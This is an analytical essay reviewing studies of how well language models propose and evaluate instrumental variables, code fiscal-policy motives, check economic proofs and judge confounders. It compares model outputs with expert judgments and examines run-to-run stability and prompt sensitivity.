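In the last step, calibration, Han fitted a rule that converts GPT-5's raw scores into the best prediction of the experts' smoothed scores. For validity, raw scores of 1 to 5 become 1.95, 2.34, 2.73, 3.11 and 3.50, so the best guess is that economists would give 3.50 to an instrument that GPT-5 gives full marks.

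GPT-5 predicted the experts' familiarity ratings considerably better than their validity ratings. The rank correlation between its ratings and theirs was 0.78 for familiarity and 0.64 for validity, where 1 would mean that GPT-5 put the candidates in the same order as the experts. GPT-5 also did better than a simple guess that gives every candidate the average score for its setting. Its typical error for familiarity was 0.30 points, compared with 0.44 for the simple guess. For validity, it was 0.27 compared with 0.33, an improvement of less than a fifth.

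### Role-play against direct requests

Han compared five ways of prompting GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two used role-play, as Han's original search had. The other three defined the term "instrumental variable" and asked for candidates directly. For each prompt and setting, GPT-4o produced ten batches of 20 candidates. The judge's calibrated scores follow.

| Prompt | Average validity | Novel | Established |
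|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, two steps | 2.54 | 34% | 23% |
| Role-play, one step | 2.56 | 31% | 21% |
| Direct, two steps | 2.74 | 18% | 44% |
| Direct, one step | 2.77 | 7% | 51% |
| Direct, one step, asking for novelty | 2.80 | 9% | 41% |

Candidates from direct requests scored slightly higher on validity, and role-play produced many more novel ones. The gap in validity is at most 0.26, or about two thirds of one step on GPT-5's raw scale. Han attributes the gap to the larger share of established instruments among the direct answers, because novel candidates averaged about 2.5 whichever prompt produced them. Adding a request for instruments that nobody had used before made little difference.

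A researcher needs only one good instrument, so Han also counted how often a batch of 20 contained at least one novel candidate with a raw validity score of 3 or more. Two-step role-play produced one in 75 percent of batches, one-step role-play in 60 percent, and the direct prompts in 27 to 42 percent. This is the fairest comparison of the prompts because it applies the same threshold to all of them.

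Another of Han's figures is weak evidence of validity because it depends on low benchmarks. After merging near-duplicates such as "campus safety" and "campus safety statistics", Han finds that two-step role-play produced 60 kinds of novel instrument at least as valid as the benchmark, while no direct prompt produced more than four. But each prompt's benchmark was calculated from the established instruments among its own answers. Fifty of the 60 are in the years-of-schooling and smoking settings, where, as Han acknowledges, the role-play benchmarks were only about 2.3. In the schooling setting, 22 of the 23 successes scored 2.34, equivalent to a raw score of 2 out of 5. They include school lunch programmes, anti-bullying policies and the number of books in the library.

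The judge may also be less reliable on candidates from the direct prompts. Han checked it only on the 70 surveyed candidates, all of which came from role-play. If GPT-5 overrates textbook instruments, it will inflate the scores for the direct prompts most, and scoring thousands of candidates won't remove that bias.

### Scores for variables, not for reasons

Neither the survey nor the judge measures whether GPT-4's reasons are sound. In line with the survey, Han instructed GPT-5 to "grade the instrument, not the quality of the write-up" and to focus mainly on the variable's name. An economist who thinks storms are a good instrument for the price of fish can give them a 4 regardless of the reason listed next to them.

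Experts in one of the novelty groups gave farmers' access to credit an average rating of 4.00, above the benchmark of 3.67, even though GPT-4's reason for it was inadequate. GPT-4 argued that access differs from farmer to farmer, which doesn't establish independence, so if the experts were right about the variable, it was for some other reason.

The 6,000 later candidates are even less informative about reasons, because the judge didn't see the original answers. GPT-5 first rewrote every answer as a standard card, with a sentence or two each on relevance, exclusion and independence. Han did this so that the format wouldn't reveal which prompt had produced the candidate, which is sensible for comparing prompts. But where GPT-4o had given no argument for independence, GPT-5 supplied one.

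*IV Co-Scientist* (Sheth, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did assess the reasons, in a smaller exercise. It describes a system in which one model proposes instruments and other critic models accept or reject them. A faculty-level economist reviewed the critics' objections, the lists of accepted and rejected instruments, and one case in detail, the effect of women's literacy on how many children they have. The economist found the critics' reasoning and choice of confounders generally sound. That is encouraging, but the paper only summarises the economist's opinion in words and gives no count of agreements.

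The economist also noticed that accepted and rejected instruments often differed in generality rather than validity. The accepted ones tended to be broad and little debated, while the rejected ones were more specific and often had known critics. In GPT-4o's lists for the effect of national income on carbon emissions, for example, the system accepted "policy reforms" and "industrial or resource endowments" and rejected distance from the equator. "Policy reforms" is hard to fault only because it doesn't specify a reform. Resource endowments can obviously affect emissions directly, since a country with a lot of coal is likely to burn it whatever its income.

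The system's treatment of two American policies looks equally arbitrary. To estimate the effect of poverty on cholesterol, it accepted a state's minimum wage as an instrument but rejected the state's tax credit for low earners. Both policies raise the incomes of low-paid workers, and both may be more generous in states that also spend more on health. Sound objections to individual instruments don't guarantee a good selection, because a vague proposal gives a critic less to object to.

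### Sorting policy changes by motive

Economists who study government budgets have long judged exogeneity from text. If a government cuts taxes because a recession has started, comparing tax cuts with later growth reveals little about the effects of the cuts. Christina and David Romer therefore read historical documents to find out why each tax change happened. They treated a change as exogenous if its stated motive was unrelated to the current state of the economy, such as a wish to reduce an inherited deficit or to shrink the state.

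The sorting greatly affects the estimates. As *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026) recounts, economists who use only the exogenous changes find that raising taxes by 1 percent of GDP shrinks output by nearly 3 percent over about two years. Broader measures of tax changes give a much smaller effect.

In *AI Meets Fiscal Policy*, Das, Furceri and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, for this kind of reading. They had it code government spending in 64 countries from the quarterly reports of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm. To test the model, they gave it 200 reports and the same questions that the Romers had answered about them by hand in a 2019 study of financial crises.

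GPT-4.1 identified the same motive as the Romers in 32 of 34 cases of fiscal expansion and 44 of 45 cases of austerity, and the same direction of policy in 14 of 16 expansions and 18 of 19 austerity cases. Das and colleagues left out four expansions in which the Romers had counted large bank rescues as spending while the reports also described ordinary cuts. Including them lowers agreement on the direction of expansions to 14 of 20.

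Das and colleagues checked whether GPT-4.1 found each motive that the Romers had recorded. A report could have several motives, so GPT-4.1 could list extra ones without lowering its score. But an extra or missing motive can change the verdict on exogeneity. In a Finnish report, GPT-4.1 missed that rising interest rates and pressure on the government's financing lay behind the austerity. Das and colleagues classify spending cuts with that motive as endogenous in their database.

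The comparison with the Romers also didn't test the exogeneity verdicts directly. Das and colleagues used a different prompt for the database, instructing GPT-4.1 to pick out exogenous spending actions based strictly on the motives in the text. In one example that shows the risk of this, GPT-4.1 coded Ecuador's removal of petrol and wheat subsidies in late 1982 as exogenous, with 90 percent confidence, because the stated aim was to contain budgetary pressures. But Latin America was then in a debt crisis and foreign lenders were withdrawing. An economist who knew this would at least have hesitated, because those pressures may well have been the kind of financing stress that the rule excludes.

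Das and colleagues also compared the database with one by Adler and co-authors, which records spending cuts motivated mainly by medium-term deficit reduction. Adler's team found 138 country-years with cuts of at least 0.5 percent of GDP, and GPT-4.1 had coded exogenous cuts in one or more quarters of 96 percent of those years. But GPT-4.1 coded such cuts in 27 percent of all the quarters it read. If those quarters were spread at random, about 71 percent of years would contain at least one, so the 96 percent is clearly better than chance, but by less than it first appears.

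Close agreement on the labels doesn't guarantee similar estimates. Bhasin and Loungani, in *Identifying Episodes of Fiscal Austerity*, used language models to code austerity in 17 rich countries from International Monetary Fund reports. Their episodes differed from those of Adler's team in only a small subset of cases, yet gave smaller multipliers, meaning smaller effects of austerity on output. Bhasin and Loungani link the gap largely to differences in how long the policies lasted and how endogenous they were.

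The economists' own coding is also open to dispute, and a model that agreed perfectly with the Romers would repeat any errors they made. In *Min(d)ing the President*, Lieb, Jassem and colleagues (2025) built a measure of tax news from the public communications of American presidents since the Second World War. In the 2021 version, this measure helped predict tax changes that the Romers had coded as exogenous, and controlling for it reduced the estimated effect of those changes on output. People who expect a tax change may adjust before it happens, which distorts the estimate. Mertens and Ravn had tested for this bias by controlling for implicit tax rates instead, and found no difference.

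In *Identifying Monetary Policy Shocks in Newspapers using GPT*, Betz, Bofinger and colleagues had a GPT model read 7,620 newspaper articles and classify decisions by the European Central Bank as expected or unexpected. This is related to judging exogeneity but different, because an unexpected decision can still be endogenous. For example, the bank might cut interest rates because it saw a recession coming before the newspapers did.

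In all of these policy studies, the model reads a motive that someone else wrote down, whereas GPT-4 had to generate its own reasons for Han's instruments. GPT-4.1's agreement with the Romers is good evidence that it can identify the stated motive in a report, but much weaker evidence that it can determine whether the motive is genuine, and governments have an incentive to present forced cuts as long-planned reforms.

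Researchers are now using the method where they have no earlier hand coding to check it against. In *A Narrative Fiscal Consolidation Dataset for Sub-Saharan Africa*, Abdel-Latif, Bechchani and colleagues (2026) used AI assistance to identify deficit-cutting measures with long-term motives in reports covering 1990 to 2024. Their dataset is the first of its kind for the region. The 200 reports on which GPT-4.1 matched the Romers all concerned OECD members, which are mostly rich countries.

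## Tests with discredited instruments and model critics

Economists seldom agree that an instrument is valid, but they sometimes agree that one is invalid, because a single path to the outcome that bypasses the treatment is enough to invalidate it. An instrument that the literature has rejected is therefore a good test question. If a model proposes it, or approves it when asked to look for flaws, the answer is known to be wrong even if the model's reasons sound sensible.

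Sheth and colleagues used this idea to test IV Co-Scientist, their system of proposers and critics. They ran it with five models from 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, Alibaba's QwQ, and a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

### One proposer and two critics

The system starts from a treatment, an outcome and a short description of the context. A model playing an economist proposes five instruments, and a separate prompt produces five possible confounders. One critic then judges exclusion, and another judges independence by comparing each instrument with the confounders. The system keeps an instrument only if both critics approve it.

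The two critics look for different flaws, so they don't fully double-check each other. If rain affects civil war by flooding roads, only the exclusion critic is meant to catch the problem, and the independence critic may be right to approve the instrument. But a good instrument has to pass both. If each critic wrongly rejected a fifth of good instruments, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) would pass.

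The independence critic's verdict also depends on how many confounders it receives. When Sheth and colleagues varied the number for the effect of national income on health, one confounder was too few for a meaningful check, while ten led the critic to reject plausible instruments. The prompts may also bias both critics towards approval, because they end by requesting the answer in the form "Answer = [Valid]" and give no form for a rejection.

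### Accepted and discredited instruments

Sheth and colleagues first tested whether the system could recover accepted instruments. They chose five effects that economists have studied with instruments: military service on earnings, education on wages, housing on crime, healthcare on mortality, and migration on wages. An LLM judge then rated how close the surviving proposals came to the instrument in the literature, with 1 as the top score. (A second measure, "exact match", is really a similarity score between the two phrases, so 0.74 doesn't mean that 74 percent of the proposals were identical.)

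The stronger models usually scored well on this conceptual match. GPT-4o scored between 0.74 and 1.00, and o3-mini and QwQ both scored 1.00 for military service and education. The lowest score among these three was o3-mini's 0.53 for housing. The small Llama model scored between 0.42 and 0.76.

A high score shows that a model can identify instruments economists have used, but not that it can identify which are valid. For example, the study behind the education setting used quarter of birth, which Bound, Jaeger and Baker criticised in their warning about weak instruments.

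The second test used an instrument that researchers had come to reject. Sheth and colleagues checked whether each model still proposed it. They then added it to the list of candidates either way and ran the critics.

| Effect under study | Discredited instrument | Models that proposed it (of 5) | Models whose critics missed it (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income on civil conflict | Rainfall | 4 | 1 |
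| Body mass index on blood pressure | Mendelian randomization | 4 | 3 |
| Church attendance on crime | Rainy days | 5 | 1 |
| Turnout on parties' vote shares | Rainfall | 3 | 2 |
| Protests on consumer prices | Rainfall | 5 | 2 |
| Total (of 25) | | 21 | 9 |

The last column is uncertain because the table it comes from is labeled inconsistently. Sheth and colleagues code each critic result as 1 or 0, and their caption and text describe 1 as a successful catch. But the arrow in the column heading marks lower numbers as better, which would make 1 a miss. The appendix names the five instruments but doesn't resolve the inconsistency. The counts here treat 1 as a miss because that fits the paper's other remarks that the critics could often detect flawed instruments and that the small Llama's critics failed on instruments it hadn't proposed. If 1 means a catch, the critics missed 16 of 25 instead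 of 9.

Under the interpretation used here, the critics let through 7 of the 21 discredited instruments that their own model had proposed. This is better than having no critic, but a researcher who relied on the system would still have received a discredited instrument, with two approvals, in 7 of the 25 cases.

Both tests probably depend on what the model has memorized from the literature. A discredited instrument was once accepted, so it appears in many articles alongside the treatment and outcome. The small Llama was the worst at recovering accepted instruments and also proposed the fewest discredited ones, two of five. It may have memorized less of the literature.

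Four of the five discredited instruments are based on rain, so a critic could pass most of the test by recalling that economists distrust rain as an instrument. The critics did not flag these instruments in 6 of 20 cases. They did not flag Mendelian randomization in 3 of 5 cases, but those may not all be mistakes. Mendelian randomization uses inherited genetic variants as instruments, and epidemiologists still use it widely. It fails here when a variant affects blood pressure other than through body weight, as some variants do.

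The second test also included no valid instruments, so a critic that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The first test partly makes up for this because it counted only proposals that the critics had not rejected. But it used different treatments and outcomes, and it doesn't show how many valid instruments the critics rejected.

### Rainfall, growth and civil war

The rainfall case shows what a competent critic would have to work out. Slow growth may cause civil war, but war also slows growth, and bad government can cause both. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) used changes in rainfall as an instrument for growth in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. Rainfall was plausibly relevant to growth because most farms there depended on rain. In the median African country, only 1 percent of cropland was irrigated.

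They estimated that a five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by more than 12 percentage points. That is an increase of nearly half, since 27 percent of their observations had a conflict, which they defined as fighting that killed at least 25 people in a year.

Miguel and colleagues discussed several ways rain might affect conflict other than through growth, and these would bias the estimate in different directions. Rain raises growth, and growth reduces conflict, so wetter years should be more peaceful, as they were in the data. If floods also destroy roads and keep government troops from reaching rebels, rain causes some conflict directly, and the estimate understates the effect of growth. But if mud keeps both armies from fighting, rain prevents some battles directly, and the estimate overstates that effect.

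To test the second possibility, they checked whether rain reduced the usable road network and found no significant relationship. This is weak reassurance, because the standard error was about five times the estimate. A post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog calls the test suggestive but not definitive, and notes that a heavy rainy season in Zambia can cut off whole districts for months.

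Miguel and colleagues also considered that dry years might bring heat waves, which could make people more violent. They replied that conflict responded most to growth in the previous year, and tempers should have cooled by the following year. That reply is weaker for wars with at least 1,000 deaths a year, where growth in the same year had the larger estimated effect.

Heather Sarsons's *Rainfall and conflict* (2015) found stronger evidence against the instrument in Indian districts downstream of dams, where incomes depend much less on rain. If rain affected riots only through income, it should have predicted riots poorly in those districts, but it predicted them about as well as elsewhere. Drought in neighbouring districts might explain this by bringing poor migrants, and trouble, into the districts with dams, but rain would then still be affecting riots by a route other than local income.

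Mellon reviewed 289 studies that link weather to social variables. Using sensitivity analysis, which measures how large a violation would have to be to change a result, Mellon found that many of the violations were large enough to overturn existing findings. Gallen and Raymond (2021), in *Broken Instruments*, catalogued about 960 instrumental-variable articles and found that economists had used weather as an instrument for variables including commodity prices, pollution, migration, water quality and managers' moods. Several of these variables could plausibly affect civil war.

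Not every variable on such a list violates exclusion. Suppose drought lowers farmers' incomes, so they pay less tax and the army grows weaker. Rain still affects conflict through the economy. As Gallen and Raymond point out in a similar case, this undermines the explanation that poor people rebel because they have little to lose, but it doesn't by itself mean that rain affects conflict other than through growth. Exclusion fails if drought instead drives herders onto other people's land and fights break out over wells regardless of national income.

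How an instrument is measured also matters. Some election studies use rain on polling day as an instrument for turnout. The blog post *Piranhas in the rain* (2020) reports Mellon's point that many of these studies compare the day's weather with the usual weather for that date. But a wet election day often comes in a wet month, and the month's weather may have affected voters in other ways. A critic given only the word "rainfall" can't determine whether a study has dealt with this.

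Sheth and colleagues scored only whether the critics rejected the instrument, not why. A critic that rejected rainfall by objecting that drought lowers tax revenue would therefore get the same credit as one that identified the herders.

### Criticism that leads to a revision

The critic's reasons matter more in Han's adversarial review, because the model that proposed the instruments has to respond to them. Han gave the proposed list to a second model, the critic, told it the purpose was to find instruments, and asked why each variable might not be valid. Han then gave these arguments to the first model and asked it to revise its selection.

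The critic objected to weather as an instrument for the price of fish because "bad weather can also discourage customers from coming to the market". Han calls this objection compelling, and Graddy addressed the same worry at Fulton. The proposer responded by replacing weather with global climate patterns such as El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years.

That answers the objection but makes the instrument nearly useless. El Niño lasts for months, so it can't explain why whiting cost 65 cents one day and a dollar the next. It may still be open to the original objection, since it also changes the weather on land. Graddy's better solution was to keep the storms and control for rain and onshore weather. Han made that response less likely by asking for a revised list of instruments rather than a way to rescue the old ones.

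Han observes that many of the revised instruments were weak or varied little between individuals. The bias formula shows how such a revision can increase bias even when it makes the instrument "more exogenous". In the earlier invented example, the bias was −0.04/0.20, or −0.2. If a revision halves the covariance with hidden demand to −0.02 but cuts the covariance with price to 0.05, the bias doubles to −0.4.

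The college list changed in a similar way. The proposer kept variables about distance and transport, but replaced library size and classroom technology with the share of renewable energy on campus, the number of green spaces and campus medical facilities. Han suggests that these may be closer to exogenous, but that is doubtful, because rich and selective colleges can afford solar panels and clinics as well as libraries. The share of renewable energy would probably also be a weak instrument, since few applicants choose a college for its energy source.

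For years of schooling, the proposer kept state education laws but renamed them more precisely as the minimum years of schooling a state requires. It also added the availability of programmes for the GED, an American certificate for people who left high school without a diploma. Exclusion fails if the certificate helps someone get a better job without extra years of school, which it might.

Han considers the revised answers more sophisticated overall, but the economists in Han's survey rated only the original candidates. The exercise also can't show whether the critic can tell good instruments from bad ones, because Han told it to argue against every variable. Han warns that the proposer might reject every candidate unless it is asked for a list. An instrument may therefore survive more because the prompt requested a list than because the proposer defended it well.

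### Finding a flaw or reciting one

A model could object to rainfall as an instrument without doing any causal reasoning. Miguel and colleagues' own article discusses floods, troop movements and heat waves, and later authors added many other routes from rainfall to conflict. Training on that literature would be enough for a model to reproduce the objections.

For a researcher who is considering rainfall, a recited objection is just as useful as an original one. According to the blog post *It may be time to reconsider weather variables as instruments* (2022), Mellon recommends that researchers search the literature for such objections. Language models should be good at helping with that. But a model can't recite objections to a new instrument, and Han wanted GPT-4 to find new instruments. Nobody has published a critique of campus green spaces, for example. Reliance on memory would also explain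 why the instruments that Sheth and colleagues' model critics rejected were often ones that researchers had already criticized.

Pairs of invented cases that differ in a single fact can separate the two abilities. Suppose a school district assigns its buses to routes by lottery, and some buses break down more than others. A researcher uses breakdowns as an instrument for attendance, to estimate its effect on test scores. In one version, the buses only take children to school, and children whose bus breaks down stay at home. In the other, the same buses also take children to evening tutoring, so a breakdown can lower scores even if no child misses school. A critic passes only if it approves the first version and rejects the second for the right reason. A critic that rejects everything passes no pairs, and one that guesses gets both verdicts right a quarter of the time.

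Another test uses real flaws that haven't been published. *Can AI do replications?* tried this with ten problems in Moretti's 2021 study of how the size of a local cluster affects inventors' output. Its author had found the problems while writing a comment on the study and believed nobody else knew about them. The author's grades averaged 5.8 out of 10 for GPT-5.2, 5.9 for GPT-5.4, and 2.3 for Refine, a commercial reviewing tool.

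The test included an instrument from Moretti, who used patenting by firms in other cities to instrument for the size of a local cluster. Both GPT models questioned exclusion, because an event at a firm, such as a breakthrough, can raise its patenting in every city at once. All three systems also found a serious coding error in how the instrument was built. But for another of Moretti's designs, both GPT models missed strong assumptions that the study had neither stated nor defended. The test used only flawed analyses, so the scores don't measure how often the models would raise false alarms about sound ones.

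### Known errors in economic theory

Models can also be tested on an error whose correction came out too recently for them to have learned it. Toda (2026) did this with a flawed proof in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* The paper provides evidence about how well models criticise arguments in general, not about instruments, but it uses much newer models than IV Co-Scientist does.

Toda chose four published theory papers with errors that he had helped to identify or correct. The most informative is a 1985 article on asset bubbles by Jean Tirole, because the correction appeared in a journal only in May 2026, although a working paper had been online since July 2025. In part of the proof, Tirole infers that once the value of certain assets becomes negligible, interest rates must settle at the level they would have without those assets. That doesn't follow, because interest rates could rise without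 limit while the economy's capital shrinks toward zero.

Toda asked Gemini 3.5 Flash, Refine, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to check the proof. None identified the real error unprompted. Gemini called the proof "logically sound" and defended it through several rounds of objections, conceding only when Toda uploaded the published correction. ChatGPT Pro raised several issues at the start but still judged the result and its core logic correct.

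Once Toda pointed to the faulty step, ChatGPT Pro agreed that the inference was unjustified. After several more prompts, it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. It probably didn't just recall the answer, because Toda had switched off its memory and web search, and the counterexample differed from the published one. Claude also admitted that the step was unjustified, but its counterexample violated one of Tirole's assumptions.

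ChatGPT Pro did much better on two papers with older corrections. At the first request, it found the errors in a 1992 proof by Narayana Kocherlakota and a 2019 proof by John Stachurski and Toda, though the abstract of Toda's paper states that no model located a true error without substantial guidance. Corrections to these proofs appeared in 2023 and 2020, so the model may have seen them in training, but the errors may also have been easier to find. Toda considered ChatGPT Pro's corrected proof for the 1992 paper more elegant than the published one, which suggests that the model did more than copy.

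The conversations about Tirole leave open how much understanding a concession shows. Toda's main objection was correct, so a model that gave way to any persistent user would also have reached the right answer. ChatGPT Pro's counterexample is more convincing than its agreement because anyone can check it. A model criticizing an instrument usually can't supply anything so decisive. It can describe how mud might keep two armies apart, but showing whether that happened often enough to matter in 41 African countries requires evidence about roads and battles.

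## Asking the same question again: repeated runs, rewording and option order

Han's tables of instruments came from a single run of GPT-4. A second run might have given different verdicts and reasons, because language models choose their words partly at random. Two ways to test an answer are to repeat the question and to change details of it that shouldn't matter.

*Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?* (Huntington-Klein and Murray, 2024) reports the fullest direct test of this kind. The study had three 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge whether a variable is a confounder. This differs from judging whether a variable is a valid instrument, but both require a judgment about common causes. The results are too old to show what current models can do, but the design is still useful because it measures separately whether answers are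 correct and whether they are stable.

### A placebo that seemed to save lives

The questions concerned the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of drugs for men who had survived a heart attack. It enrolled patients from 1966 to 1969 and assigned 2,789 of them to a placebo. *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2016) reports that 15 percent of the men who took at least 80 percent of their placebo pills died within five years, compared with 28 percent of those who took fewer. The pills had no active ingredient, so the two groups must have differed in some other way.

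The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* discusses possible reasons. People who take their pills faithfully may also live healthier lives, and a man who develops a serious complication may both stop taking his pills and die sooner. A later aspirin trial found the same pattern in its placebo group, where 5 percent of those who took their pills faithfully died, compared with 22 percent of the others.

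This makes the placebo group a rare chance to check a list of confounders against a known answer. For that reason, *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation* (Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues, 2024) used it too. The true effect of the placebo on mortality is almost certainly zero, so the gap should disappear if researchers control for the right variables in the right way.

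In 1980, the trial's investigators controlled for 40 characteristics recorded at the start, but the gap shrank only from 13.1 to 9.4 percentage points. Many people took this as a sign that such adjustments were hopeless. Murray and Hernán later reduced the gap to 2.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.1 to 7.0. Some of the improvement came from how they treated missed visits. The 1980 analysis assumed that a man who missed a visit had taken none of his pills, but men close to death were more likely to miss visits. Most of the rest came from controlling for changes during the trial, such as new illnesses and medicines, which statisticians had no method for in 1980. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) reports a further analysis with a main estimate of 0.01 points, though the interval ran from about −12 to 13.

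These studies produced several expert lists of confounders. Debertin and colleagues compiled the newest, adding variables such as depression and education and removing 19 that had no evidence of a link.

### What the models had to answer

Huntington-Klein and Murray collected 172 variables. Most, including the trimmed variables, came from the expert lists. The other 60 were "non-confounders", such as hair loss and short-sightedness, which none of the earlier studies had selected.

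They asked about each variable in two ways. The direct question was whether the variable is a confounder, with the options "not a confounding variable", "a confounding variable" and "not sure". The indirect method used two questions, one about the variable's relationship with taking the medication and the other about its relationship with mortality. A variable counted as a confounder if the model's answers linked it to both.

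The main prompts included three solved examples and told the model to reason step by step before choosing a letter. GPT-4o and Claude answered each prompt ten times, and o1-preview answered each once. Huntington-Klein and Murray wanted to know whether the models could recall what experts had written, not whether they could work out the answer from scratch. When asked about confounders in the Coronary Drug Project by name, GPT-4o and Claude both mentioned the placebo group without a hint, so they had probably seen some of the literature in training.

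The prompts didn't include the trial's name. They also left out that all the patients had survived heart attacks and that the medication was a placebo, so the models had less information than the experts did.

### How well the labels matched the experts'

With the indirect method, Claude labelled 80 to 86 percent of the expert-selected variables as confounders, but it also labelled 65 to 74 percent of the rejected ones as confounders, so the label is a very weak signal. If half the variables on a list are real confounders and the labelling rates are 83 and 70 percent, roughly the midpoints of those ranges, a variable that Claude calls a confounder has a 54 percent chance of being one (83/153), compared with 50 percent without the label.

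(These percentages probably count only variables that Claude called confounders in all ten runs. Averaged over runs, Claude used the label 89.5 percent of the time across all 172 variables, which would be impossible if both of the lower ranges were averages too.)

The scoring rule explains some of the excess. A variable counted as related to mortality even if the model classified the relationship as purely statistical, with no causation in either direction. Hair loss could count, because older men tend to have less hair and die sooner. o1-preview classified all 172 variables as related to mortality.

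The direct question avoids this problem, but the models didn't do well on it either. They recognised most of the confounders from 1980, but only GPT-4o recognised even half of the ten that Murray and Hernán added in 2016. All three models were more likely to choose the variables that Debertin and colleagues had removed than the ones they had added.

Rejecting the 2016 additions may have been reasonable. All ten are conditions or medicines recorded during the trial, such as angina and diuretics, which the 1980 list included only as they stood at the start. If "medication X" were a real drug, taking it could have caused some of these, and controlling for a result of the treatment can bias the estimate. This concern doesn't apply because medication X was a placebo, but the models had no information showing this.

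### Ten runs, ten explanations

With the direct question, Claude gave the same answer in all ten runs for 65.1 percent of the variables, and GPT-4o for 63.4 percent. With the indirect method, Claude's figure rose to 75.6 percent and GPT-4o's fell to 40.1 percent. GPT-4o's answers split five to five or six to four on 22.6 percent of the variables.

The answers vary because a model generates text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly at random and partly based on the text so far. Huntington-Klein and Murray point out that each run produces a different explanation, which changes the odds of each final answer.

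Suppose the variable is diuretic use. In 60 percent of runs, the model starts by writing that men on diuretics are sicker and already have many pills to take, then concludes "confounder" 95 percent of the time. In the other 40 percent, it starts with how diuretics act on the kidneys and concludes "confounder" only 10 percent of the time. Overall, it answers "confounder" in 61 percent of runs (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10). A researcher who reads only one of these answers sees a verdict that follows from the reasons given and can't tell that other runs reach the opposite verdict.

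The explanations aren't the only source of variation. When the prompt asked for a letter and nothing else, GPT-4o still wavered on many variables.

### Agreement that chance would produce

If a model calls nearly everything a confounder, its answers to two versions of a question will usually agree even if it pays no attention to the variable. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

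κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two sets of answers would match if they were unrelated but each kept its own proportion of "confounder" labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the invented example below, a model judges 100 variables twice, with the question worded differently each time. In the first row it answers "confounder" 90 times under each wording, and in the second row 50 times.

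| Model | Both "confounder" | Answers differ | Both "not a confounder" | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "confounder" 90% of the time | 82 | 16 | 2 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |
| Says "confounder" 50% of the time | 42 | 16 | 42 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |

For the first model, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, so the observed agreement of 84 percent is only slightly above chance. The second model's answers also agree 84 percent of the time, but in its case this is good evidence that the model responds to the variable.

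o1-preview resembled the first model. Huntington-Klein and Murray report that it gave the same verdict under the direct and indirect methods for 87.7 percent of variables, yet kappa was only 0.16. Chance alone would have produced agreement of about 85 percent. Even the 87.7 percent is flattering, because it leaves out some of the non-confounders. Across all 172 variables, o1-preview answered "confounder" 58.7 percent of the time with one method and 93.6 percent with the other, so the two can't have agreed on more than about 65 percent. Kappa was also low for Claude (0.21) and GPT-4o (0.24).

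Huntington-Klein and Murray also used kappa to measure agreement between answers given with and without an explanation. They sorted variables by whether the model called them confounders in all, some or none of the ten runs. With the direct question, kappa was 0.41 for Claude and 0.13 for GPT-4o, so writing an explanation first changed the answers considerably.

With the indirect method, the reported kappa is exactly 1 for both models, which would mean that explanations made no difference. I can't reconcile that with the randomness in the runs.

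If GPT-4o calls a variable a confounder nine times in ten, about 35 percent of batches of ten runs would put that variable in the "all" group, and nearly all the others would put it in "some". Two batches would therefore disagree almost half the time. GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers on 60 percent of the variables, so at least a few of them should have changed groups between batches. The perfect score may come from a mistake in handling the data.

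### Moving the options and changing the words

For the direct question, Huntington-Klein and Murray also moved "not sure" from last to first in the list of options and changed nothing else. The designation (all, some or none of the ten runs) changed for 36.7 percent of variables with Claude and 65.7 percent with GPT-4o.

Those figures overstate the effect of the order, because some variables would have changed groups in a second batch of ten even with the original order. Complete reversals are better evidence. Claude switched between never and always calling a variable a confounder for 8 of the 172 variables (4.6 percent), and GPT-4o did so for 28 (16.3 percent). Random variation can't plausibly explain these reversals, because even if a model were evenly split on a variable, the chance of ten identical answers followed by ten opposite ones is about one in half a million.

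This test used two of the six possible orders of its three options. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses all 24 orders of four options, measures how often the most common answer appears, and separately scores whether that answer is correct.

Word order within a question can also matter. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that some models judged causal statements much less accurately when the text mentioned the effect before the cause, especially if the text had no explicit causal word such as "causes".

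Newer models can be far more stable and still be wrong. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics and had each model select genes from it in ten separate runs. The task involves no causal judgment, but it has a reference answer from standard statistical software. When asked to choose 20 borderline genes, each model returned the same list every time. Gemini's list matched the reference exactly. GPT-5.2's list scored 0.14, which corresponds to about 5 of the 20 reference genes, and Claude's list contained none of the reference genes.

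In another version, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. It may simply have failed to read the table, but a researcher who checked only for consistency would have found no problem. Wording still affected the answers. Gemini's lists barely overlapped between a prompt that emphasised statistical significance and one that emphasised the size of the effect, although that change in emphasis could justify some of the difference.

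### A hundred runs with GPT-5.4

*SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) provides a more recent test of choosing variables to control for. It presents a system that helps medical researchers study whether an early measurement can stand in for a later outcome. Li and Wei tried the system on a trial of HIV drugs, where the early measurement was each patient's 20-week count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The trial assigned the drugs at random but couldn't do the same with CD4 counts. Patients who started out sicker may have both lower counts at 20 weeks and worse survival, so the analysis has to control for their condition at the start.

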